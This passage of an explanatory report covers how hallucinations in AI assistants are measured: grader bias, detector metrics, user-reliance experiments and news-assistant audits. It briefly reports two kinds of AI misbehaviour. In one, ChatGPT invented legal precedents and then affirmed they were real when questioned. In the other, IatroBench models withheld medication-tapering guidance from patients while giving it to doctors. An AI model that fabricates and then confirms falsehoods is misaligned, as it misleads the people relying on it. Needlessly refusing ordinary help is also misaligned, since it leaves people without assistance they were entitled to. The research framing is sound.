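Correcting several models' scores with one pair of error rates is cheaper than labelling answers from each of them. It works only if the grader is equally good at judging every model's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen otherwise. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. The table shows how many points Gemma was ahead, with Mistral Large as the grader:

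| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Grader's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| PPI++, with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the uncorrected verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much larger. Fiedler measures a grader's quality by J, which is r + p − 1, the denominator of the correction formula. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Here it was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by a number close to zero greatly magnifies small errors. PPI++ identified the right leader but exaggerated its lead.

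The published figures for FACTS Multimodal suggest a similar problem. Its grader passed 64.2% of the answers that people judged complete enough. So even if all of Gemini 3 Pro's answers had been complete enough, the grader should have passed only about 64% of them. It passed 68.4%, and the correction formula therefore estimates that 109% of the answers were complete enough, which is impossible. Either the validation sample was too small to measure the grader's error rates well, or those rates were different for Gemini's answers.

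Fiedler recommends publishing r, p and J with their margins, separately for each model in a comparison. If J is low or clearly differs between models, he advises weakening the claim rather than searching for a correction that gives a better result. Even with good figures for J, a comparison can still be wrong when two models are nearly equal. In mathematics, the test detected no clear difference in J, but the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen.

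### Preference for length, fluency and related models

A grader's mistakes can also depend on features of an answer unrelated to its truth. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), early tests found that model graders often agreed with people but favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers. Later work has linked this self-preference to how predictable the text is to the grader, so graders may favour their own answers partly because the phrasing is familiar.

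Self-preference is hard to measure, because a strong model's answers may deserve the high marks it gives them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares how a grader ranks its own answer to a medical question with how other graders rank the same answer. Every grader ranked its own answers more favourably than the other graders did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

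One explanation is that a model that has learned something false will repeat it when answering and then miss the error when grading. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that this needn't be favouritism, because a grader that got a hard question wrong may also approve another model's wrong answer to it. The paper therefore counts only how much more likely a grader is to prefer its own bad answer than it is to prefer a similarly bad one from a comparable model. This distinction matters for understanding the cause, but less for using the score, because a grader that approves its own false answers inflates its own measured accuracy either way.

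The evidence for favouring related models is more mixed:

- *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as graders. They were modestly more lenient towards answers from their own family, after allowing for how strict each grader was and how good each model's answers were.
- In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested graders that read images as well as text, nine of twelve pairings among models based on Qwen showed a preference for the related model.
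- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gemma and LLaMA graders raised their smaller relatives' win rates by 3.8% and 2.6%, while a Qwen grader lowered its relative's by 2.8%.

These effects are too small to change most comparisons between a good model and a poor one, but they could reverse a narrow lead. We can't assume the same figures apply to a test with short reference answers, where a grader's preferences have less influence.

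Using graders from different companies only partly reduces their bias towards their own model families. For FACTS Grounding, Cheng and colleagues average the verdicts of a Google model and an OpenAI model to reduce this bias. If both graders favour their own families, Google's and OpenAI's models each still get half the benefit, while Anthropic's and xAI's get none. For FACTS Parametric, which has short reference answers, they compared Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only grader with a panel of models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The rankings stayed the same, so they kept the single grader.

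To test whether the grader is biased toward longer answers, an evaluator can add a few true but unnecessary sentences to each answer in a set that people have already labelled, then grade the answers again. If more of the wrong answers now pass, length is affecting the verdicts.

### Mistakes that people share

All these checks treat human labels as correct, but the same features can mislead people. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators from their own research team judge four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts over three rounds. The evaluators didn't know which chatbot had written which answer. In the first two rounds, they scored qualities such as correctness and relevance from 1 to 5. In the third, they reported errors in answers to prompts that referred to things that didn't exist.

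The evaluators often confused one quality with another. They judged correctness by depth or by how up to date an answer was, relevance by consistency, and groundedness by depth. One evaluator marked down an answer that named a single public health problem at the Olympics, although the prompt had asked for only one. The three evaluators gave the same travel plan the lowest, middle and highest scores for relevance. Removing the names of the qualities from the form and leaving only the questions did not end the confusion.

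The evaluators also tended to reward long answers with many references, whether or not the references were good, and they missed well-formed errors. For example, when asked about a UNESCO charter on AI education, Gemini correctly answered that it did not exist but then listed changes that UNESCO had supposedly made, and none of the evaluators reported this.

Three evaluators are too few to establish how common these mistakes are. Oliveira and colleagues also didn't vary an answer's length while keeping its accuracy the same, so they can't show that length caused the higher scores. But the evaluators were researchers who knew the study's purpose, and ordinary users might well miss more.

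The result means that agreement between people doesn't show that their judgments are correct. Two people who both trust a fluent answer with twelve references can agree and both be wrong. A model grader that makes the same mistake will then appear accurate. The airline should therefore have people label one quality at a time, starting with whether each claim matches the fare rules, and require them to copy out the passage that supports it. It could also slip in some answers with deliberate errors to see how many its labellers catch.

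### Why detector scores don't compare

A hallucination detector is a grader that looks for false or unsupported content, and some detectors mark the exact words at fault. Suppose an assistant writes "The certificate has to arrive within 30 days" when the limit is actually 90 days. One person might mark "30", another "30 days", and a third the whole sentence. All three have found the same error, but a detector that marks "30 days" will match only one of them exactly.

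Belikova and Rykov show how much a detector's score depends on how it is calculated. They take a single prediction, in which a detector has marked certain words, and score it against annotations by character, word, named item and sentence, using the usual measure for each. The scores range from 0.27 to 1.00. A detector with a published score of 0.9 may therefore be no better than one with 0.5 on another benchmark.

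They also measured the effect on real annotations. Mu-SHROOM, a set of model answers with marked hallucinations, has about 11 people's markings for each of its 154 English examples. Belikova and Rykov treated one person's markings as if a detector had produced them, and scored them against everything that any of the others had marked:

| Measure | What earns credit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | Marking exactly the same passage | 0.07 |
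| Character F1 | Marking many of the same characters | 0.57 |
| Span Coverage F1 | Marking something inside the passage | 0.75 |

When they scored the same markings against only the characters that most of the others had marked, exact span F1 rose to 0.29 and Span Coverage F1 fell to 0.41. Even a careful person can therefore score very poorly as a detector under a strict measure. Span Coverage F1, a lenient measure that Belikova and Rykov propose adding to the existing ones, gives a perfect 1.00 to a detector that marks one character in each faulty passage. They recommend publishing it with a measure of how much of the passage the detector marked.

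Some benchmarks contain mistakes that models made in ordinary tasks, while others contain false statements inserted on purpose. A detector that finds inserted errors may miss the kind an assistant makes. To choose between two detectors, the airline should run both on the same sample of its own assistant's replies, with the same human labels and the same measure.

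## Measuring what users believe and whether they are right to

Like Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators, ordinary users can miss errors in a fluent answer. Experimenters measure how many wrong answers people believe by showing them answers already known to be right or wrong, then recording what they think of each one and what they do with it.

### Setting up the experiment

An airline could test its customers' trust in five steps:

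1. Collect real replies from the assistant and have staff check each one against the fare rules.
2. Show each participant a random mix of right and wrong replies without revealing which are which.
3. After each reply, ask how likely it is to be correct, from 0% to 100%.
4. Ask for a decision that depends on the reply, such as the date by which to send a death certificate, and record whether the participant opens the fare rules first.
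5. Compare the beliefs and decisions with the staff's verdicts, and afterwards tell participants which replies were wrong.

The most useful results are the share of correct replies that people accept and the share of wrong ones. Appropriate reliance combines them into the share of all decisions that are right. Microsoft (2024) tells designers that this requires people to know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. Subtracting the assistant's accuracy from people's average belief shows how far they overestimate it. The AUROC of their beliefs shows how well they separate right replies from wrong ones, as it does for a model's own confidence.

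Some participants would have given the same answer without the assistant, so agreeing with a reply doesn't prove that someone relied on it. A comparison group that gets no AI replies shows how often people reach the same answer on their own.

### How trust can rise while decisions get worse

Suppose the airline shows customers 100 replies, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. It then adds a friendly explanation to every reply and repeats the test with new customers. The figures are invented:

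| Measure | Short replies | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief that a reply is correct | 68% | 85% |
| Correct replies accepted | 56 of 70 (80%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Wrong replies accepted | 9 of 30 (30%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Appropriate reliance | 77% | 72% |
| Average belief minus accuracy | −2 points | +15 points |

Customers now trust the assistant more and accept 84 replies instead of 65. But they make the right decision less often, because the explanations led them to accept 12 more wrong replies and only 7 more correct ones. A satisfaction survey would probably still make the explanations look like a success.

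Appropriate reliance also depends on how often the assistant is right. If the acceptance rates stayed the same but the assistant were right 95% of the time, the explanations would raise appropriate reliance from about 80% to 87%. Yet out of 1,000 replies, customers would accept 35 wrong ones instead of 15. The share of wrong replies accepted, which is 1 − n in the expression for knowledge risk, more than doubles regardless of the assistant's accuracy. An evaluator should therefore publish both acceptance rates, not just the combined figure.

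Experimenters often make about half the answers wrong, because with fewer errors they would need far more participants to study how people react to them. Seeing so many errors may make participants more suspicious than ordinary users, who see them less often. If so, the experiments understate how readily people accept wrong answers.

### How well people tell right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own. Their experiments had 301 participants, each of whom saw 40 questions. The participants read an answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that it was correct, but did not see the model's confidence, which the team calculated from token probabilities. In the experiment with ordinary explanations, which 122 of the participants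 took, the AUROC values were:

| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so people did only slightly better than chance. The models' internal figures contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

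People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. This may explain part of the overestimate, since participants who were used to better answers would have seemed overconfident. It doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

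The other 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how much certainty they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging the answers. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with replies of about nine words that gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant whose wording matches its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. People's beliefs became better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's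 answer would have been right 39%. Recognising a doubtful answer is therefore mainly useful to someone who can look up the correct one or ask a person, as an airline's customer usually can.

### Expressions of doubt

The proposal by Yona and colleagues that models should hedge uncertain claims works only if people act on the hedges. The evidence is fairly strong that they do. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening words:

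| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every published figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. Chance could therefore explain the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", but not the gap between "not sure" and "sure".

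Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether hedges also lead to better decisions. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group got no AI answers. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were right for half the questions. One of these three groups saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", in half the answers. Another saw impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", and the third saw no hedges.

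People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than those who saw none. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. The experimenters placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was wrong. Half the answers were wrong, so rejecting right and wrong answers more often by the same amount would not have changed people's accuracy. The improvement means they became more sceptical of the wrong answers in particular, perhaps because the hedges made them think harder or look elsewhere. Kim and colleagues reach the same conclusion in an analysis they had not planned, and add that people still accepted some wrong answers.

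A real assistant should do better than random hedging, since it can hedge the answers it has least confidence in. But a model's confidence doesn't perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so some false answers will still come without a warning. People may trust those answers more once they are used to seeing warnings on others, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

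### Explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 80 crowdworkers decide whether claims were true, with the help of either a language model's explanations or a search engine. People with explanations worked much faster and were about as accurate as those with a search engine. But they relied too much on explanations that were wrong, even though an explanation should help people spot a mistake by giving them something to check.

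Si and colleagues then had the model argue both for and against each claim. This reduced over-reliance, but people still did not significantly outperform those who used a search engine. Showing people both search results and explanations did not help more than showing search results alone. The team concludes that explanations may not reliably replace reading the sources, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences.

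*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the main result with a larger group. The researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, and found signs that explanations, contradictions and sources affected reliance. They then gave 308 people answers prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, but attributed them to an invented model called Theta. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources.

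Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as in the invented airline example. People relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. The evidence for this second finding is weaker, because the contradictions arose naturally in only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and those three may have differed from the rest in other ways.

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed crowdworkers two answers to the same question and asked which they trusted more. The experimenters had made one answer worse by basing it on partly relevant passages or on the model's memory alone. People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons. When they saw the same pairs again with explanations, they chose it in 165.

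The difference is that the explanations in the experiments by Si and Kim gave reasons to believe the answer, whereas Łajewska and Balog's were always truthful and described how well sources supported the answer or what it left out. For example, an answer written from memory carried a notice that it had "no traceable origin". Even with these explanations, people chose the better answer only 55% of the time. Those who chose the other one often found it clearer or more practical. Some people said that sources didn't matter for questions of opinion.

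The improvement from 28% to 55% is also less certain than 300 comparisons would suggest. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the comparisons. Seeing the same pair again with a new notice may have prompted participants to change their choice. Because the worse answers were not necessarily false, the study can't show whether such notices stop people from accepting false statements. An airline could test this by labelling each sentence that its fare rules don't support and counting how many wrong replies customers accept.

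### Citations and how often people check them

Citations could help because people read the sources, or mislead because people take the presence of a link as evidence. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. In March 2024, 303 people put ten questions of their own to a website that passed them to GPT-4. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links to relevant web pages, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

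Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. After adjusting for age, education and similar differences, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust.

The study's figures only weakly support the claim that random citations raise trust. Answers with random citations scored about 0.13 points higher than answers with none (0.39 − 0.27, before rounding). There were about 870 ratings of such answers, and ratings varied by more than 2 points around the average, so the margin of error is at least 0.2 points and the true effect could be zero. When people checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. The study gives better evidence that relevant citations raise trust, but it doesn't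 show whether that trust is justified, because the team didn't record which answers were correct.

The 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues recorded whether the AI's answers were correct. Links to sources increased users' reliance on correct answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced their reliance on wrong ones. Of the tested features that a designer can simply add to an answer, only sources did both.

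How much sources help must depend on whether people look at them. Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked if the participant moved the mouse over it, which displayed the web address. By this generous standard, people checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (just under 10%), and 58% of the participants who saw citations never checked one. People who checked trusted the answer less, probably in part because those who already doubted it were more likely to check. Finding a random link didn't make people trust later answers less.

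People check more when the task gives them a reason. In an experiment described below, participants judged whether a statement was true and were given a single Wikipedia link, which most groups opened in nearly 60% of tasks. Sohn, Hong and Park found in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* that adding "I'm not sure" raised checking from 30% to 70%, but a study of six participants only justifies running a larger test. An airline shouldn't assume its customers check at any of these rates. It can count how often they open the fare rules from a real reply, which is better evidence than asking them how often they check.

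### Hiding doubtful statements

If people don't check a doubtful statement, the assistant could mark it or leave it out. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested both options on 148 employees of IBM, where both researchers work. Each participant read four ChatGPT-written biographies of little-known people and, after each one, judged whether one statement about the person was correct, for a total of 592 judgements. On average, 43% of the claims in the biographies were false.

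| How the biography appeared | Trust in the system, 1–5 | Correct judgements | Opened the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| False content highlighted in orange | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| True content highlighted in blue | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| False content removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| False content made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

The vague version might say that someone moved "to another country in the 1950s" instead of "to Paris in 1950". Users trusted the biography significantly more when false content was hidden by either method than in the other three versions. They also made significantly more correct judgements than when false content was highlighted, but the improvement over the unchanged biography could be due to chance. Users opened the reference less often when false content was highlighted, but this difference could also be due to chance.

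Higher trust was deserved here, since the edited biographies contained no known errors. However, participants in those groups had an easier task, because they had not read the false statements in the biography before judging them, whereas the other groups had. The result shows that people are less likely to believe a falsehood if they haven't read it in the assistant's output. This is a good reason to hide errors, but it isn't evidence that people became better at detecting them.

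Do and Geyer also relied on people to label every claim, so the system hid only content that a person had judged false. An automatic detector would miss some false claims and hide some true ones. Hiding content could then be worse than highlighting it, because users couldn't see or challenge what had been removed. Do and Geyer recommend testing the method with imperfect labels. An airline could do so by running its own detector and counting how many correct deadlines it hides along with the wrong ones.

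### How far the results apply to newer models

Most of these experiments used models now several generations old, including GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and none used a model released in 2026. Separate teams using different questions and models have confirmed two of the main results: persuasive explanations increase belief in wrong answers, and stated doubt reduces belief. These results probably still hold, because they depend on how people read as much as on which model wrote the text.

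The percentages may be different now. If NIST's warning about over-reliance is right, people may miss a larger share of errors as models improve. But people also have more experience with AI now and may have learned where it fails. Only a new experiment with a current assistant and its actual users can show which effect is larger.

### What a questionnaire can and can't show

A questionnaire is much cheaper than an experiment because nobody has to establish which answers were correct. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, offer one that takes about four minutes. Users rate ten statements from strongly disagree (−2) to strongly agree (+2). The statements form five pairs, one positive and one negative, on factual accuracy, sources, logic, misleading presentation and response to correction. If p is the rating of the positive statement and n the rating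 of the negative one, the score for a pair is:

s = (p − n) / 4

The overall score is the average of the five and runs from −1 to 1. In a trial in October and November 2025, 193 people each tried two of five chatbots. The average scores were 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for sources and 0.09 for misleading presentation. Ratings of the ten statements were consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 (values above 0.8 count as good).

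Suppose a customer believes the assistant's false statement that the certificate has to arrive within 30 days. The customer strongly agrees that "The response was factually reliable" and strongly disagrees that the assistant often produced false information. The accuracy score is (2 − (−2)) / 4 = 1, the highest possible. Customers who are completely deceived can therefore give an assistant a perfect score, and Cronbach's alpha will not reveal the problem because their answers are consistent.

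Müller and colleagues call the result "perceived reliability", warn that users can't report errors they don't detect, and note that nobody has yet compared the scores with an objective measure. Participants in their trial asked about things they already knew and tested the assistant with false premises, so they were better placed than most users to catch mistakes. One item also works badly for a good assistant, because users rate whether "False or fabricated information was easy to recognize", and those who received no false information can't judge that.

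Questionnaires can also miss differences in behaviour. In Do and Geyer's experiment, people gave the unchanged and orange-highlighted biographies almost identical trust ratings, yet were right 78% of the time with one and 66% with the other. That gap may be chance, but if it is real, the ratings did not reflect it. A questionnaire can still show whether customers feel able to check a source or correct the assistant. To learn whether their trust is justified, the airline needs answers it has already checked.

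### Pritchard's case against trusting generative AI

Experiments can show whether people accept correct answers, but not whether they are right to accept them. Philosophers disagree about whether people gain knowledge by simply believing what an accurate assistant tells them.

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that generative AI is reliable, in the sense that its answers are probably correct, but argues that this does not make it trustworthy. He holds that a trustworthy source must also be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong. For example, someone who considers only the odds of a lottery has excellent grounds for expecting a ticket to lose, but does not know that it has lost, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because newspapers take care to print the right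 numbers.

Pritchard argues that generative AI resembles the lottery more than the newspaper. It learns to imitate expert answers regardless of whether they are true, so it could easily have given a false answer instead of a true one. If a person believes something only because an AI system's answer stated it, they therefore lack knowledge, even if the belief is true. Pritchard adds that it is a mistake to trust these systems as we trust people, because a trustworthy person tells us what they believe and generative AI has no beliefs. He notes that some researchers disagree about whether it understands what it writes.

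His other main example is a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails every time. He argues that nobody should trust it because it could easily fail. But a 1% chance of death is reason enough to refuse the parachute, without any separate idea of safety. The lottery is a better example because winning is so unlikely, but it shows only that good odds aren't enough for knowledge, not that acting on them is unreasonable. A customer choosing a seat can reasonably act on an answer that is 99% likely to be right, though one with a large refund at stake should check the rules.

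Asking a question repeatedly and in different wordings gives some evidence of whether an answer is safe in Pritchard's sense, meaning that it couldn't easily have been wrong. Accuracy scores can't settle this. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, any correct one would have been luck. But GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 attempts right in most of the question families in Humanity's First Exam, and an answer that stays correct across that many attempts and wordings seems safe. Safety seems to differ between questions and between models, so Pritchard's verdict on generative AI as a whole is too broad.

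Pritchard could reply that users don't know which questions are safe, and someone who trusts every answer forms beliefs the same way whether the question is safe or not. Steyvers and colleagues' results support him, since people reading ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Pritchard also doesn't say that people should stop using AI, since they can gain knowledge from it if they check its answers independently. However, Ding and colleagues' participants seldom even looked at a source's address.

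### Conditions for warranted reliance

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, ask what would justify relying on a particular answer. They object to judging reliance only by whether people accept correct answers. One customer may accept a correct deadline after reading the fare rule, and another because the reply sounded official. Both count as appropriate reliance, but only the first customer had good grounds. Karnatak and colleagues propose three conditions, all of which an AI system has to meet:

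| Condition | What the system must do | How an airline might test it |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic humility | Show the limits of an answer in a way that users can act on, and keep doing so when they ask again | Question a wrong reply and see whether the assistant repeats it |
| Epistemic access | Let users inspect, question and challenge the basis of an answer | Time customers as they look for the rule behind a reply |
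| Resistance to epistemic injustice | Take users' knowledge and needs seriously, whoever they are | Ask the same question as a travel agent and as a first-time passenger |

The tests in the last column are only suggestions, since Karnatak and colleagues present principles rather than a scoring system and set no pass marks. Existing measurements suggest that many assistants would struggle with all three conditions.

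On humility, they describe a US court case in which ChatGPT invented legal precedents and then confirmed that they were real when a lawyer asked. This also counts a little against Pritchard, who says AI systems usually withdraw a false statement when challenged and takes this as a sign of indifference to truth. On access, they cite a test of three legal research tools that hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Some of the hallucinated responses cited real sources that didn't support the claim, as also happened with HalluHard's research questions.

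The evidence on the third condition comes from IatroBench, a medical test that presented the same clinical facts in 22 scenarios as a question from either a patient or a doctor. Across five models, the supposed doctors got more complete guidance. For instance, a psychiatrist who asked how to reduce a dose safely received details, while a patient with the same problem was told to see a professional. An automatic grader, itself a model, found no harm in 73% of the responses that a physician had rated harmful for withholding help.

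Reliance may sometimes be warranted even when one condition fails. The doctor who received full and well-sourced guidance seems to have good grounds for relying on it, even though the patient was treated unfairly. Karnatak and colleagues could answer that a system that discounts some people's knowledge may also leave relevant facts out of its answers to everyone else. That is plausible for some medical or hiring questions, but hardly plausible for a question about the deadline in a fare rule. The third condition seems better suited to judging whether a company should deploy a system than to judging whether one person may believe one answer.

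Karnatak and colleagues also summarise a rival account by Ferrario that is easier to test. On this view, people's trust in a system is justified if they reach it by a method that reliably matches trust to actual trustworthiness. Controlled experiments measure almost exactly that reliability. Reading a model's ordinary explanation is not a reliable method, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The experiment with Theta suggests that reading the sources is more reliable, but the airline would have to measure how much more for its own customers and fare rules.

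## Testing assistants in use

Customers use a model as part of a product, which also includes a search tool, instructions that users never see, and settings that the company can change at any time. In an audit, evaluators ask the finished product realistic questions and grade its answers against the facts as they stood that day.

### What changes in a finished product

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, encountered the difference between model and product in a trial that began in February 2026. Just before publishing each fact check, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim. In five months they identified 39 major errors. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real.

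The reporters had accessed the models through the interface that companies provide for software developers. OpenAI objected that consumers don't typically experience ChatGPT this way. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website gave correct answers when the company tried the same claims there. The objection to testing through the developer interface is fair, since an airline that tested only that way could miss errors caused by its own hidden instructions. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact's articles were online, where an assistant with search could find them, so the retest doesn't show what the website would have answered earlier.

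Search also introduces errors that a test of memory can't reveal. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of 12,600 answers from six chatbots, includes an example. A BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. When asked for this share, a model instead found an English-language industry site with the more widely circulated figure of 10–12%, and answered 10%. The auditors counted this as an error because the article was their reference. They would probably have accepted the same answer if they had used the industry site as the reference.

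Products also change without notice. In May and June 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, collected AI assistants' answers to questions about the news for their study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). By 16 October, the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, so the ChatGPT results were for a model that most of its users no longer had.

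### How to run an audit

An airline could audit its assistant in six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of customers' real questions, in their own words, and remove personal details.
2. Put each question to the assistant through the customers' own app or website, in a new conversation. Record the date, the settings, the user's location and the version, if the supplier discloses it.
3. Write down the correct answer for that date and keep a copy of the fare rules behind it.
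4. Ask the same questions again on other days.
5. Have two experts grade each reply without knowing which version wrote it. They should record false statements, missing facts, bad citations and refusals separately.
6. Publish the questions, reference answers, replies and grades.

Even after 300 random questions with no errors, the airline can be about 95% confident only that the true error rate is below 1%. Repeating questions is a poor substitute for adding new ones, because a model that gets a question wrong on Monday will often get it wrong on Tuesday. If the airline asks n questions k times each, and ρ is the correlation between repeated grades for the same question, the answers are worth only this many independent ones:

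effective sample = n × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers. If ρ, the correlation between answers to the same question, is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 43 independent answers. The repeats are still useful for finding out when an answer changes.

An organisation with no log of customers' questions can generate test questions from its own documents. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) generated 22,000 question-and-answer pairs from the British government's website and used them to test 11 models with an adaptation of FActScore. This method can cover every published rule, but the generated questions don't reflect how often customers ask about each one, and they leave out questions that no rule addresses.

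Customers may also ask a public assistant about the airline. The British consumer organisation Which? tried several, and Copilot wrongly said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund after a cancellation or delay. Meta's assistant got the timings and amounts of delay compensation wrong. An airline can't correct those products, but if it audits them too, it will know what its customers are likely to believe when they call.

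### News answers from four assistants

For the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions were based on audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" A total of 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, opinion presented as fact, editorialising and context. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

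The journalists found a significant issue of some kind in 45% of the answers. This is the figure that people usually quote, but it isn't the share of answers that were false. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and that includes answers with no sources at all. Only 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy, and 14% lacked important context. One assistant also accounts for much of the total:

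| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. On accuracy the four hardly differed, with rates between 18% and 22%.

Results varied widely by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Death tolls rise for weeks, and an assistant may combine articles from different days. Outdated information was common even in answers about simple facts. In late May 2025, Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died on 21 April.

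Several features of the study make its percentages hard to apply to ordinary use. The broadcasters asked each assistant to use their material where possible. Few users would do this, and it may have encouraged false attributions. In one case Gemini, asked to use Radio France, presented a satirical radio segment as evidence about Elon Musk. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had better sources than usual. The journalists worked for organisations that compete with these products for audiences, and may have judged all four assistants too strictly. The assistants' names were hidden, but this only prevented the journalists from favouring one over another.

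Project teams then rechecked every issue that a journalist had called significant, which should have removed most false alarms. The teams don't report a similar check of the answers that passed, so errors that a journalist missed were probably never caught.

The BBC had run an earlier round with answers from December 2024, so the results for its own questions can be roughly compared. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, too large a drop to be chance. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance because the first round had only 362 answers and the second 237. The second round used free versions of the assistants, while the first used some paid ones, which would tend to hide an improvement. But the broadcasters had to choose the second round's questions further ahead, so fewer covered breaking stories, which would make any improvement look larger.

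The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 results, alongside a survey in which 10% of people used chatbots for news. Even when cited today, the 45% figure describes assistants that ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

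### The same questions every day

Full Fact designed its next project to catch changes that a single round of testing would miss. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that its fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* says they tested five models. For the first report, in autumn 2026, staff manually graded repeated answers to 22 questions and published the questions with their benchmark answers. The questions range from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

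Staff scored five things:

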